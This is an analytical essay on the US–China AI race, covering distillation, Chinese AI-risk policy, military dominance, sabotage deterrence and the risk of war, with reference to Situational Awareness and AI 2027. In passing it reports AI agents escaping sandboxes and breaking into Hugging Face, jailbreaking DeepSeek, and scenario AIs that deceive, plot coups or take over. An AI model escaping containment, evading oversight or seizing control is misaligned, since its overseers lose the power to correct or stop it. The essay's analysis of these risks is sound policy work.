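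OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained of distillation in February 2026, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, the White House accused groups based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

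The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also consider DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

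The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later updates to those models. They also have an interest in attributing China's progress to copying. But three American companies had made similar complaints months earlier, and the scale that Anthropic reported is hard to explain as ordinary use.

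Of the channels in the forecasts, secrets have probably mattered more than weights, since researchers talk and change jobs all the time, but nobody has shown publicly how much China gained from them. The evidence for distillation is much better. Like secrets, distillation helps only developers that can train their own models. It also works only on models that the thief can query, so OpenBrain could protect Agent-2 from distillation by not releasing the model. A company that mainly copies released models will usually stay behind them, whereas stolen weights can let it catch up immediately.

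If Chinese companies depend on distillation as heavily as the agencies believe, each better model that American companies release helps Chinese companies improve their own. A pause in American releases would then slow China down too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than opponents of a pause expect. How much less depends on what Chinese researchers could do without American models to learn from, which the agencies have not estimated.

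## Which country is assumed to be careful

The forecasters worry about theft partly because it narrows the lead and partly because of who would then hold the model. Worries about a Chinese AI mix three claims that are easy to run together:

- A Chinese AI is more likely to be misaligned, because its developers would take fewer precautions or know less about alignment.
- Even if China could control its AI, it would put it to worse uses than the United States would.
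- Falling behind makes any country reckless.

Why it matters who wins depends on which claim is right. If Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, an American victory makes extinction less likely. If the only danger is that China would misuse its AI, an American victory matters only if someone can control the AI. If falling behind makes any country reckless, neither country is safer by nature, and a growing American lead could push China into taking more risks.

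### What the forecasts assume

Aschenbrenner says little about Chinese carelessness in *Situational Awareness*. He raises it in a parenthesis about theft, writing that China could get through the intelligence explosion first if it were willing to apply less caution. He counts "unreasonable regulation and delay" as part of that caution, so some of the speed he imagines would come from less bureaucracy. He also says the Communist Party might decide AI threatens its rule and regulate Chinese companies out of the race, though he wouldn't count on it.

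Aschenbrenner worries more about what China would do with an AI that obeyed it. Robot police and soldiers would never mutiny, and AIs could check every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection, so the dictatorship might become permanent, as no past one has. He admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and argues from its record in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and elsewhere. He doesn't claim to know the right values either, and prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes. But he expects anyone who holds superintelligence to feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. His preference for an American victory therefore depends on the US Constitution restraining whoever controls the AI.

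He doesn't assume that Americans are careful by nature, since he expects them to race recklessly if their lead is short.

In *AI 2027*, neither country is consistently careful or careless. In the race ending, the General Secretary is "genuinely scared" of misalignment, while OpenBrain's leaders have talked themselves out of worrying. In the slowdown ending, the same Chinese government gives in to wishful thinking in January 2028. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned and wants a quick remedy that sacrifices little performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. DeepCent adopts a method that looks workable to everyone in the room, though the company has even less expertise in aligning advanced AI than OpenBrain had the previous August.

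OpenBrain does much the same with Agent-4 in the race ending. Months earlier, during a security crackdown, it had fired some employees sympathetic to AI safety, or cut off their access, because they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain is two months ahead when it settles for the quick fix, so even a country that is ahead can behave recklessly because it fears losing its lead.

| Claim | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending |
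|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese AI is likelier to be misaligned | Mentioned, but the argument works without it | No, both AIs are misaligned | Yes, DeepCent gambles on an untested method |
| China would use a controlled AI worse | Central | Irrelevant, since nobody controls an AI | Hardly matters, since China never controls its AI |
| Falling behind makes a country reckless | A close race makes both sides reckless | The Americans are reckless while ahead | Yes, DeepCent thinks it can't afford to stop |

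In the race ending, the winner's nationality makes no difference to humans. If DeepCent had been two months ahead, an AI with slightly different goals would presumably have killed everyone. In the slowdown ending, nationality seems to matter a great deal, but only the Americans have a leaked memo, several dozen outside researchers and, soon, half the world's AI compute. The story never shows what a Chinese government would do with the same evidence and resources.

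Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hurried American project has a 20% chance of producing an AI that people can control, a careful Chinese project has a 60% chance, and failure means extinction. Someone who values extinction at 0, an American-controlled superintelligence at 1 and a Chinese-controlled one at 0.5 should prefer the Chinese project, which has an expected value of 0.3 compared with 0.2 for the American one. They should prefer the American project if they value a Chinese-controlled superintelligence at less than a third, as Aschenbrenner might well do because he fears a permanent tyranny. But if both projects are equally hurried and each has a 20% chance, then with the original values, replacing a Chinese winner with an American one gains only 0.1, while doubling the American project's chance of keeping control gains 0.2. The case for racing is therefore strongest for people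 who think alignment will be fairly easy and Chinese rule would be terrible.

### How seriously China takes the danger

Chinese officials began writing about loss of control before *AI 2027* came out. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework issued under the country's internet regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added a sudden leap in intelligence before these events, similar to the intelligence explosion in the American forecasts. In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

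The warnings grew stronger in November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which warned that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

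*Qiushi* had published more competitive articles that spring. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, placed China in the first tier of AI powers and described a critical window of opportunity. Two weeks later, Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, called faster AI development a strategic question for the country. A Party that wants to lead in AI but fears losing control of it is in much the same position as the American companies that warn about AI while building it.

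Some Chinese scientists want to go further. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a commentator from the *People's Daily* that safety should be the top priority with superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) included excerpts under the words "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's own.

The Party also has unusual power to enforce caution if it chooses to. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School points to 2020, when the authorities suspended Ant Group's stock market listing and the company's founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view for five years. A Chinese AI company ordered to stop would probably do so. Bequelin adds that a Party that claims to lead everything also has to take responsibility for the consequences, whereas Western governments can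 blame the market or technological progress. That gives Chinese leaders a motive to prevent a disaster, but it could also give officials a motive to hide early signs of one, as they have in other scandals.

Chinese developers are less reassuring than the regulators. Zhipu (Z.ai) signed the international safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. In September 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, announced that AI had tripled the throughput of a 100,000-chip cluster in less than two weeks, according to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026). *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called AI that improves its own development a critical path to AGI and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. Zhipu still wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

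jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that's right, they might take fewer precautions than their American rivals without being any more callous, because someone who doesn't expect an AI far smarter than people has less reason to fear losing control of one. It's an outsider's impression, though, and companies can change their minds quickly.

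### Comparing the developers

Published safety ratings favour the American companies, though their grades are also low. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic got the highest mark, a C+, and the two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, failed. None of the seven scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. The institute acknowledged that its grades were based partly on voluntary rules and disclosure, which matter less in China because the state already regulates AI there.

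The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models that September. Using a common jailbreaking technique, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An American agency has an interest in American models looking safer, but biased question selection wouldn't easily explain so large a gap. The result is evidence that DeepSeek's models are less protected against misuse, but it doesn't show that they are more likely to have goals of their own, which is what matters in *AI 2027*.

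Incidents in 2026 suggest that developers in both countries have trouble containing their models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the American models it tried had tighter restrictions and were less useful for the work. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Two incidents can't establish which country's models are safer, especially when the companies and testers choose what to disclose.

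The first claim, that a Chinese AI is more likely to be misaligned, therefore has some support, mostly because Chinese companies have weaker safeguards and a smaller pool of expertise. But the difference is one of degree, and nobody in either country knows how to align a superhuman AI. If an American superintelligence had a 50% chance of being misaligned and a Chinese one 60%, an American victory would help, but far less than an alignment method that worked for both.

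### How steady the American government is

Aschenbrenner's plan needs the American government to take AI risk seriously for years, throughout the US lead. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, his AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. In spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard.

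In September 2026, *The Straits Times* ran one headline about Trump dismissing warnings of AI doom to protect the American lead, and another about the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacking Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. So official voices in both countries were treating warnings about AI as a threat to their side's position.

By November Trump was saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Even if the change was reasonable, a government that goes from dismissing the danger to worrying about it in two months could also change back. Aschenbrenner's safety delay would have to last through at least one such change, and possibly an election.

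Chinese policy has been steadier on paper, and each document since 2024 has gone somewhat further on safety than the last. This counts against the assumption that Washington would be the careful government. It doesn't show that Beijing would be, since nobody has yet had to choose publicly between a Chinese company's best model and a safety warning.

### How China would use an AI it controlled

The evidence for Aschenbrenner's main fear is much stronger, at least inside China. Bequelin describes a state that divides neighbourhoods into small blocks and watches them through cameras, police databases and residents' committees. By some estimates, the authorities in Xinjiang have detained up to a tenth of a non-Han population of 11 million. They used an algorithm to look for "extremism" in biometric records, phone tracking and other data, then sorted people for imprisonment, indoctrination or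 surveillance. They did this before the current generation of AI, which would make such a system cheaper and more thorough.

Bequelin agrees with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI built in authoritarian countries will be bound up with authoritarianism, but he objects to the idea that AI built elsewhere is safe from it. American police use facial recognition on a large scale, and officials have mined federal databases and asked technology companies for details of people who criticised immigration enforcement online. He thinks the United States and China increasingly differ in degree rather than in kind.

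The United States has nothing on the scale of the Xinjiang camps, but Bequelin's objection gets stronger as AI gets more powerful. American courts, elections and newspapers restrain the government partly because soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders, and obedient AI would remove that protection in any country. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows this danger by leaving a small American committee in control of superintelligence. Anyone who prefers American control needs a reason to expect that committee to give its power back.

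### Whether China is racing at all

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before AI escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He found that people making this argument often began by saying they weren't China experts. Many experts had long insisted that the Chinese government and companies didn't really believe in AGI, which would mean the United States was mostly racing itself.

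Transformer makes the fullest case for this view. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state project to build AGI would require, and its top economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. Prominent scientists such as Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AGI will need a body.

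The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a single machine that changes history. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing toward other kinds of progress. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) finds that the Chinese government is preoccupied with domestic uses of AI that it can monitor and steer.

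American companies have had an interest in talking about a race with China, since it can help them seek government money and oppose regulation. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI. One official concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could put America behind its Chinese competitors. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models before release, warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times.

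People have also used the idea of a race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI first. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts that in May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. For Sacks, winning meant the world would run on American technology. In that race, six months of safety work would mean losing some sales, whereas in Aschenbrenner's it might give a rival permanent control of the world.

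These motives don't prove that the race is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true claim. Chinese companies' actions are the best reply to the sceptics. In June, Chow (2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report summarised in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

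Transformer says that investment in Chinese AI companies is tiny by American standards. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Zhipu's $2 billion would still pay for about 14 training runs of 10^26 operations, though not for experiments on the American scale.

The reason China isn't racing also matters. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on compute and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, part of China's restraint comes from a chip shortage that better domestic chips or looser export controls could end. The sceptics have shown that Beijing had other priorities up to the spring of 2026, but they can't show that it would keep them if AGI looked close and affordable.

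*AI 2027* can be checked more precisely than most forecasts. In the scenario, China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and the DeepCent collective soon controls almost half the country's AI compute. Transformer found no sign of anything like this in spring 2026. A secret effort is possible, but the one in the scenario would be hard to hide because it includes the world's largest centralised power supply for AI, at a known nuclear plant. Centralisation also narrows OpenBrain's lead. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027 because it has nearly all of China's. If five Chinese companies shared the same chips equally, each would have only a tenth of OpenBrain's compute.

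A race can also become real because people believe in it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. For this reason, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is co-writing a paper on the subject, calls the race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". By the end of 2026, the two governments were at least talking about AI, after their leaders agreed in May to start a dialogue, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

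### How *AI 2027* reached Chinese readers

If Beijing did see AGI as a race, it might control what people in China could read about that race. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* looked for signs of this in April 2025. The researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, mainly for material from the first four days after the scenario came out. They analysed nine items in detail: one mainstream article, one forum discussion, two videos and five blog posts.

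Going by the study's descriptions, four of the nine items omit the US–China race, one mentions it in passing and four discuss it. The mainstream article, which appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline of *AI 2027* with every reference to China removed. One video, an excerpt from a long podcast interview with two of the scenario's authors, stopped before the part about the race. One blogger was able to retell the theft of the model and even the part about Taiwan by calling the whole scenario science fiction, though only 24 people had viewed the post two weeks later.

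The discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had more than 155,000 views, far more than any other item with a known count. Users discussed the race openly, and many were annoyed at seeing China cast as the antagonist. Some thought the scenario was written to influence American policy. Others said China should be more hawkish towards the United States or take Taiwan, even though the scenario was meant to warn people about racing.

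The *AI 2027* website was accessible in China without special software, even though the scenario depicts a coup in China and a treacherous Chinese AI. The researchers suggest that the government may not yet have considered AGI a national security priority. If that changed, they would expect the government to block more foreign forecasts, permit a narrower range of opinions at home and issue official messages about China's own ambitions. Another possible explanation they give is that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and hardly anyone was reading the site.

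Nine items from a few days are too few to show which explanation is right, and the researchers couldn't tell whether authors, editors or officials had made the cuts. They didn't compare the coverage with American articles, which may also have dropped the geopolitics to save space. In August 2026 Sina Finance, one of the two sites that had carried the timeline without China, published a column by 余 (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*. The column summarised *Situational Awareness* for Chinese readers and described the build-up of chips and power as opening a technological competition between states.

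## What winning is assumed to bring: military dominance, sabotage and war

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect that AI could give the winner of the race a decisive advantage over everyone else, whereas a country that comes second in most technologies loses some sales and prestige. To gain that advantage, a country has to turn its lead in AI into better weapons and build them in large numbers before its rival catches up or attacks.

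### Decades of weapons research in a few years

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can mean in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead.

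If a century of progress takes a decade, research runs at ten times the normal pace, and a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary weapons research. That agrees with Aschenbrenner's estimate that "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. But the two-month lead in *AI 2027* would equal only 20 months. For it to equal 20 years, military research would have to run 120 times faster than normal.

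Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. The first superintelligences might then win without decades' worth of new weapons, by hacking and disabling a less advanced military or by threatening enemy leaders with small swarms of drones.

The Gulf War is an imperfect guide to either case. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them for years, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

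Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles. That rate wouldn't be good enough against nuclear weapons, because three of the 300 would still get through. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that the United States would risk losing even one major city to win a war with China.

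*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names the two levels of superiority separately. *Subnuclear dominance* lets a country subdue its rivals as long as nobody uses nuclear weapons, and a *strategic monopoly* lets it disarm them completely. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage as the forecasts use the term.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in what technologists say on the subject. Sceptics can't rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of yet, but an attacker would have to be almost certain of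 finding every submarine and couldn't rehearse the attack.

### From designs to factories

In *AI 2027*, the AIs design robots and weapons at superhuman speed, but people still have to buy equipment, assemble it and ship parts. The AI Futures Project bases its estimate on American car factories, which build about a million cars a month. Converting 10% of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion by then, could buy those factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. AIs watch each worker through a camera and explain where every piece goes. The conversion runs about five times as fast as the switch to war production in the Second World War.

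The robots then help build more factories. The group guesses that a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year, because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less time than that. Trade with the human economy makes the early doublings faster.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to design the new weapons | November 2027 (Agent-5) | February 2028 (Safer-3) |
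| DeepCent's distance behind at that point | 3 months | slight |
| Special zones for robot factories | during 2028 | announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | end of 2028 | expected by mid-2028 |
| State of the new forces | both countries heavily armed in 2029 | robot army still much smaller than human armies in May 2028 |

Mass production therefore starts about five months after the AI arrives in one ending and about a year after in the other, both longer than the American lead. China opens its own special zones, and the two countries arm at the same time. Even Agent-5 decides against a coup in December 2027, because humans could probably still switch it off.

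Neither ending of "AI 2027" shows a country using its lead in AI to defeat the other by force. In the slowdown ending, the American AI Safer-4 gets the better share of a bargain because the US is stronger, but the Chinese government falls because its own AI betrays it.

How much a country gains by starting production early depends heavily on the doubling time. If both robot economies double once a year, a three-month head start gives a country 19% more robots than its rival, and a two-year head start gives it four times as many. If they double every three months, the same head starts give it twice as many and 256 times as many. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead could therefore be overwhelming if doubling is fast, but only large if it is slow.

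China might also start with more factories. It builds more than twice as many cars as the United States, so converting the same share of its car plants would yield over 200,000 robots a month. If the number of robots doubled every year, the United States would have to start more than a year earlier to match that, although better designs could make up some of the difference. Aschenbrenner himself argues that China could build the largest data centres because it is better at building things, but that advantage applies equally to drones and interceptors.

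### What China does in the meantime

Hacking needs no factories, so it should be the quickest way to use a lead. In August 2027, American officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead would let them leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The attacks in the slowdown ending are much weaker. They slow DeepCent by about 25% in December, partly because it has to take precautions such as testing its training data many times for tampering. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain too, but by less. By February 2028, the Americans can use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to look for weaknesses in DeepCent's chip supply, power and staff, and DeepCent's progress is 40% slower than it would otherwise be.

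In February, AI makes research 200 times as fast at OpenBrain and 150 times as fast at DeepCent. If the 150 leaves out the effect of sabotage, DeepCent's actual multiplier is 90, and OpenBrain gains 1.2 months of DeepCent's work every month, compared with about ten days' worth without sabotage. If the 150 already includes sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier would otherwise be 250 and it would overtake OpenBrain, which seems unlikely with a fifth of the compute. On either reading, the Americans owe most of their recovery to cyberattacks that hurt China more than China's attacks hurt them.

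In December 2027 China considers going to war if it can't get a slowdown. Safer-3 later warns the President that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. The President races anyway, hoping that China won't fight and that, if it does, the two sides can reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. China doesn't fight, and the AI Futures Project barely explains why.

If China had blockaded Taiwan that December, it would have cut off only new chips from the factories that make most American AI chips. Assuming compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year on both sides and the blockade removed 80% of American growth, OpenBrain would still have had a little over three times DeepCent's compute by July 2028, instead of five times. The AIs strike their bargain that month, so the blockade alone might not have changed who was ahead. It would have reduced robot production more, since every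 robot needs new chips.

Both endings assume that nobody goes to war, and missile strikes on data centres would change either one at once. China has put 60% of its compute at Tianwan, next to a nuclear power plant, while OpenBrain has campuses across the United States, so an exchange limited to data centres would probably hurt China more. That may be one reason for China to hold back. In the slowdown ending, such an exchange would interrupt the work that produces an aligned AI, and the happy outcome might be lost. In the race ending, it could conceivably prevent extinction, because destroying most of the compute before Agent-5 took over would delay the takeover.

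Stronger sabotage would have a similar effect with less destruction. If each side could slow the other by 90%, getting from Safer-3 to the superintelligent Safer-4 would take about 20 months instead of two. Researchers would get much of the time they beg for, although attacks on data centres would also slow their work. The AI Futures Project cites a theoretical paper as evidence that defenders will eventually gain the advantage as AI improves. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect attackers to keep the advantage.

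### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues published their strategy in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027*. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Either way, other states would have reason to disable the project first, and knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

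A state would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim might never know it had been sabotaged. The state would then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer some protection from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried one would take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

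History supports the lower steps of escalation better than the higher ones. The paper cites Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American officials' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A nuclear power's AI project is therefore much more likely to be covertly sabotaged than hit by missiles.

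Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns which AI advances would lead a state to sabotage a rival. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas companies train better models all the time. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists unclear red lines, limited visibility, difficulty identifying the attacker and doubts about retaliation among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research speeds up with each new model from Agent-2 to Agent-4. China would have had to decide in advance which of these models was intolerable, and then notice when OpenBrain built it.

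AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a government may not notice a rival's progress. In *AI 2027*, China loses its last spy in OpenBrain in August 2027, a month before OpenBrain builds Agent-4. Beijing might have learned of Agent-4 only from the newspaper leak in October. Large training runs would be easier to spot, but Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. About 29,000 H100 chips could do that many in 100 days. A government could hide a cluster of that size, or build several in case one was hit.

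Sabotage also works only if it stops a project, and a project can recover because developers keep backups of their weights and researchers remember what they have learned. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises this doubt, along with the problem of red lines nobody can monitor. In *AI 2027*, for example, DeepCent loses 40% of its speed and still reaches superintelligence.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a project under threat of sabotage must be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt it. That probably means SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale. Aschenbrenner wants American companies to keep out even the most capable states. If they succeeded, they would protect their lead from theft, but a frightened rival could then stop them only with missiles.

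Misunderstandings could increase the danger. A company might mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, or miss a real one. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its forces. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of sabotage means, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects.

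Critics have asked whether MAIM is a prediction or a proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) treats it as both, arguing that states will want to sabotage threatening projects anyway and that the right measures could make this a stable form of deterrence. The objections weaken the second claim more than the first. If red lines are vague and projects are hard to see, a government may still attack, but it may hit the wrong target or act too late.

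Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models the race as a simple game. The United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but when the game is played only once, both choose sabotage and carry out the attacks that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary. Another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), proposes instead to make American AI more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that a project nobody can stop frightens rivals into striking early.

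### Why a longer lead could bring war

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing for the sake of argument. They assume that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A government that believed this would see a rival's project as a threat to its country's existence. It would have to attack before the AI was finished, because afterwards it would be helpless. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but the government might hope to keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres limited.

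They allow that a country could race without a serious risk of war if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win.

The third exception applies for most of *AI 2027* and prevents war. DeepCent is never more than a few months behind, so China has a reason to keep trying to catch up. China considers war in December 2027, when the American merger threatens to make the US lead too large to close.

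Aschenbrenner's plan meets none of the three conditions. He expects China to understand the stakes, the largest cluster in his plan would need 100 gigawatts, too much to hide, and he wants a lead of about two years. That lead would give the United States time for safety work, but it would also give China the strongest reason to attack. According to a RAND paper quoted in Import AI, preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Aschenbrenner wants American leaders to hold nearly the same expectations, and he expects Chinese leaders to come to share them.

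*Situational Awareness* says in a footnote that everyone will have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before somebody gains a permanent lead. It proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win, including a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But China would have to trust a country that could soon break that promise without consequence. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government falls two years after signing a peace treaty.

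Katzke and Futerman argue that the race carries two dangers besides war. The first is that a country could lose control of its AI, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. For the advantage to be decisive, the AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up, and control is hardest when AI improves that quickly. The second danger arises if the country keeps control. The few people in charge of the AI would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the United States could stop being a democracy even if it won the race. If a country had, for illustration, an 80% chance of avoiding each danger after avoiding the ones before it, its chance of avoiding all three would be only about 51%.

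If winning is that dangerous, both countries should prefer that neither builds superintelligence, and each should race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*. But in Root's game, each side does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does. The two models differ because Katzke and Futerman think a winner may well lose everything anyway.

The argument that a race for dominance leads to war is weakest where it assumes that a country with a reason to attack will do so. The United States had a reason to attack China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964, but it didn't. Leaders who aren't sure that a rival's project will succeed, or that a war would stay limited, may put off the decision until it's too late. A country might also want a modest lead without expecting it to be decisive, which would give its rivals less reason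 to strike. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a government that wants to be years ahead because it expects such a lead to bring total dominance. A lead of a few months is less likely to start a war, but by Aschenbrenner's own account it may leave no time for safety.

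## Whether the rivals can agree to slow down

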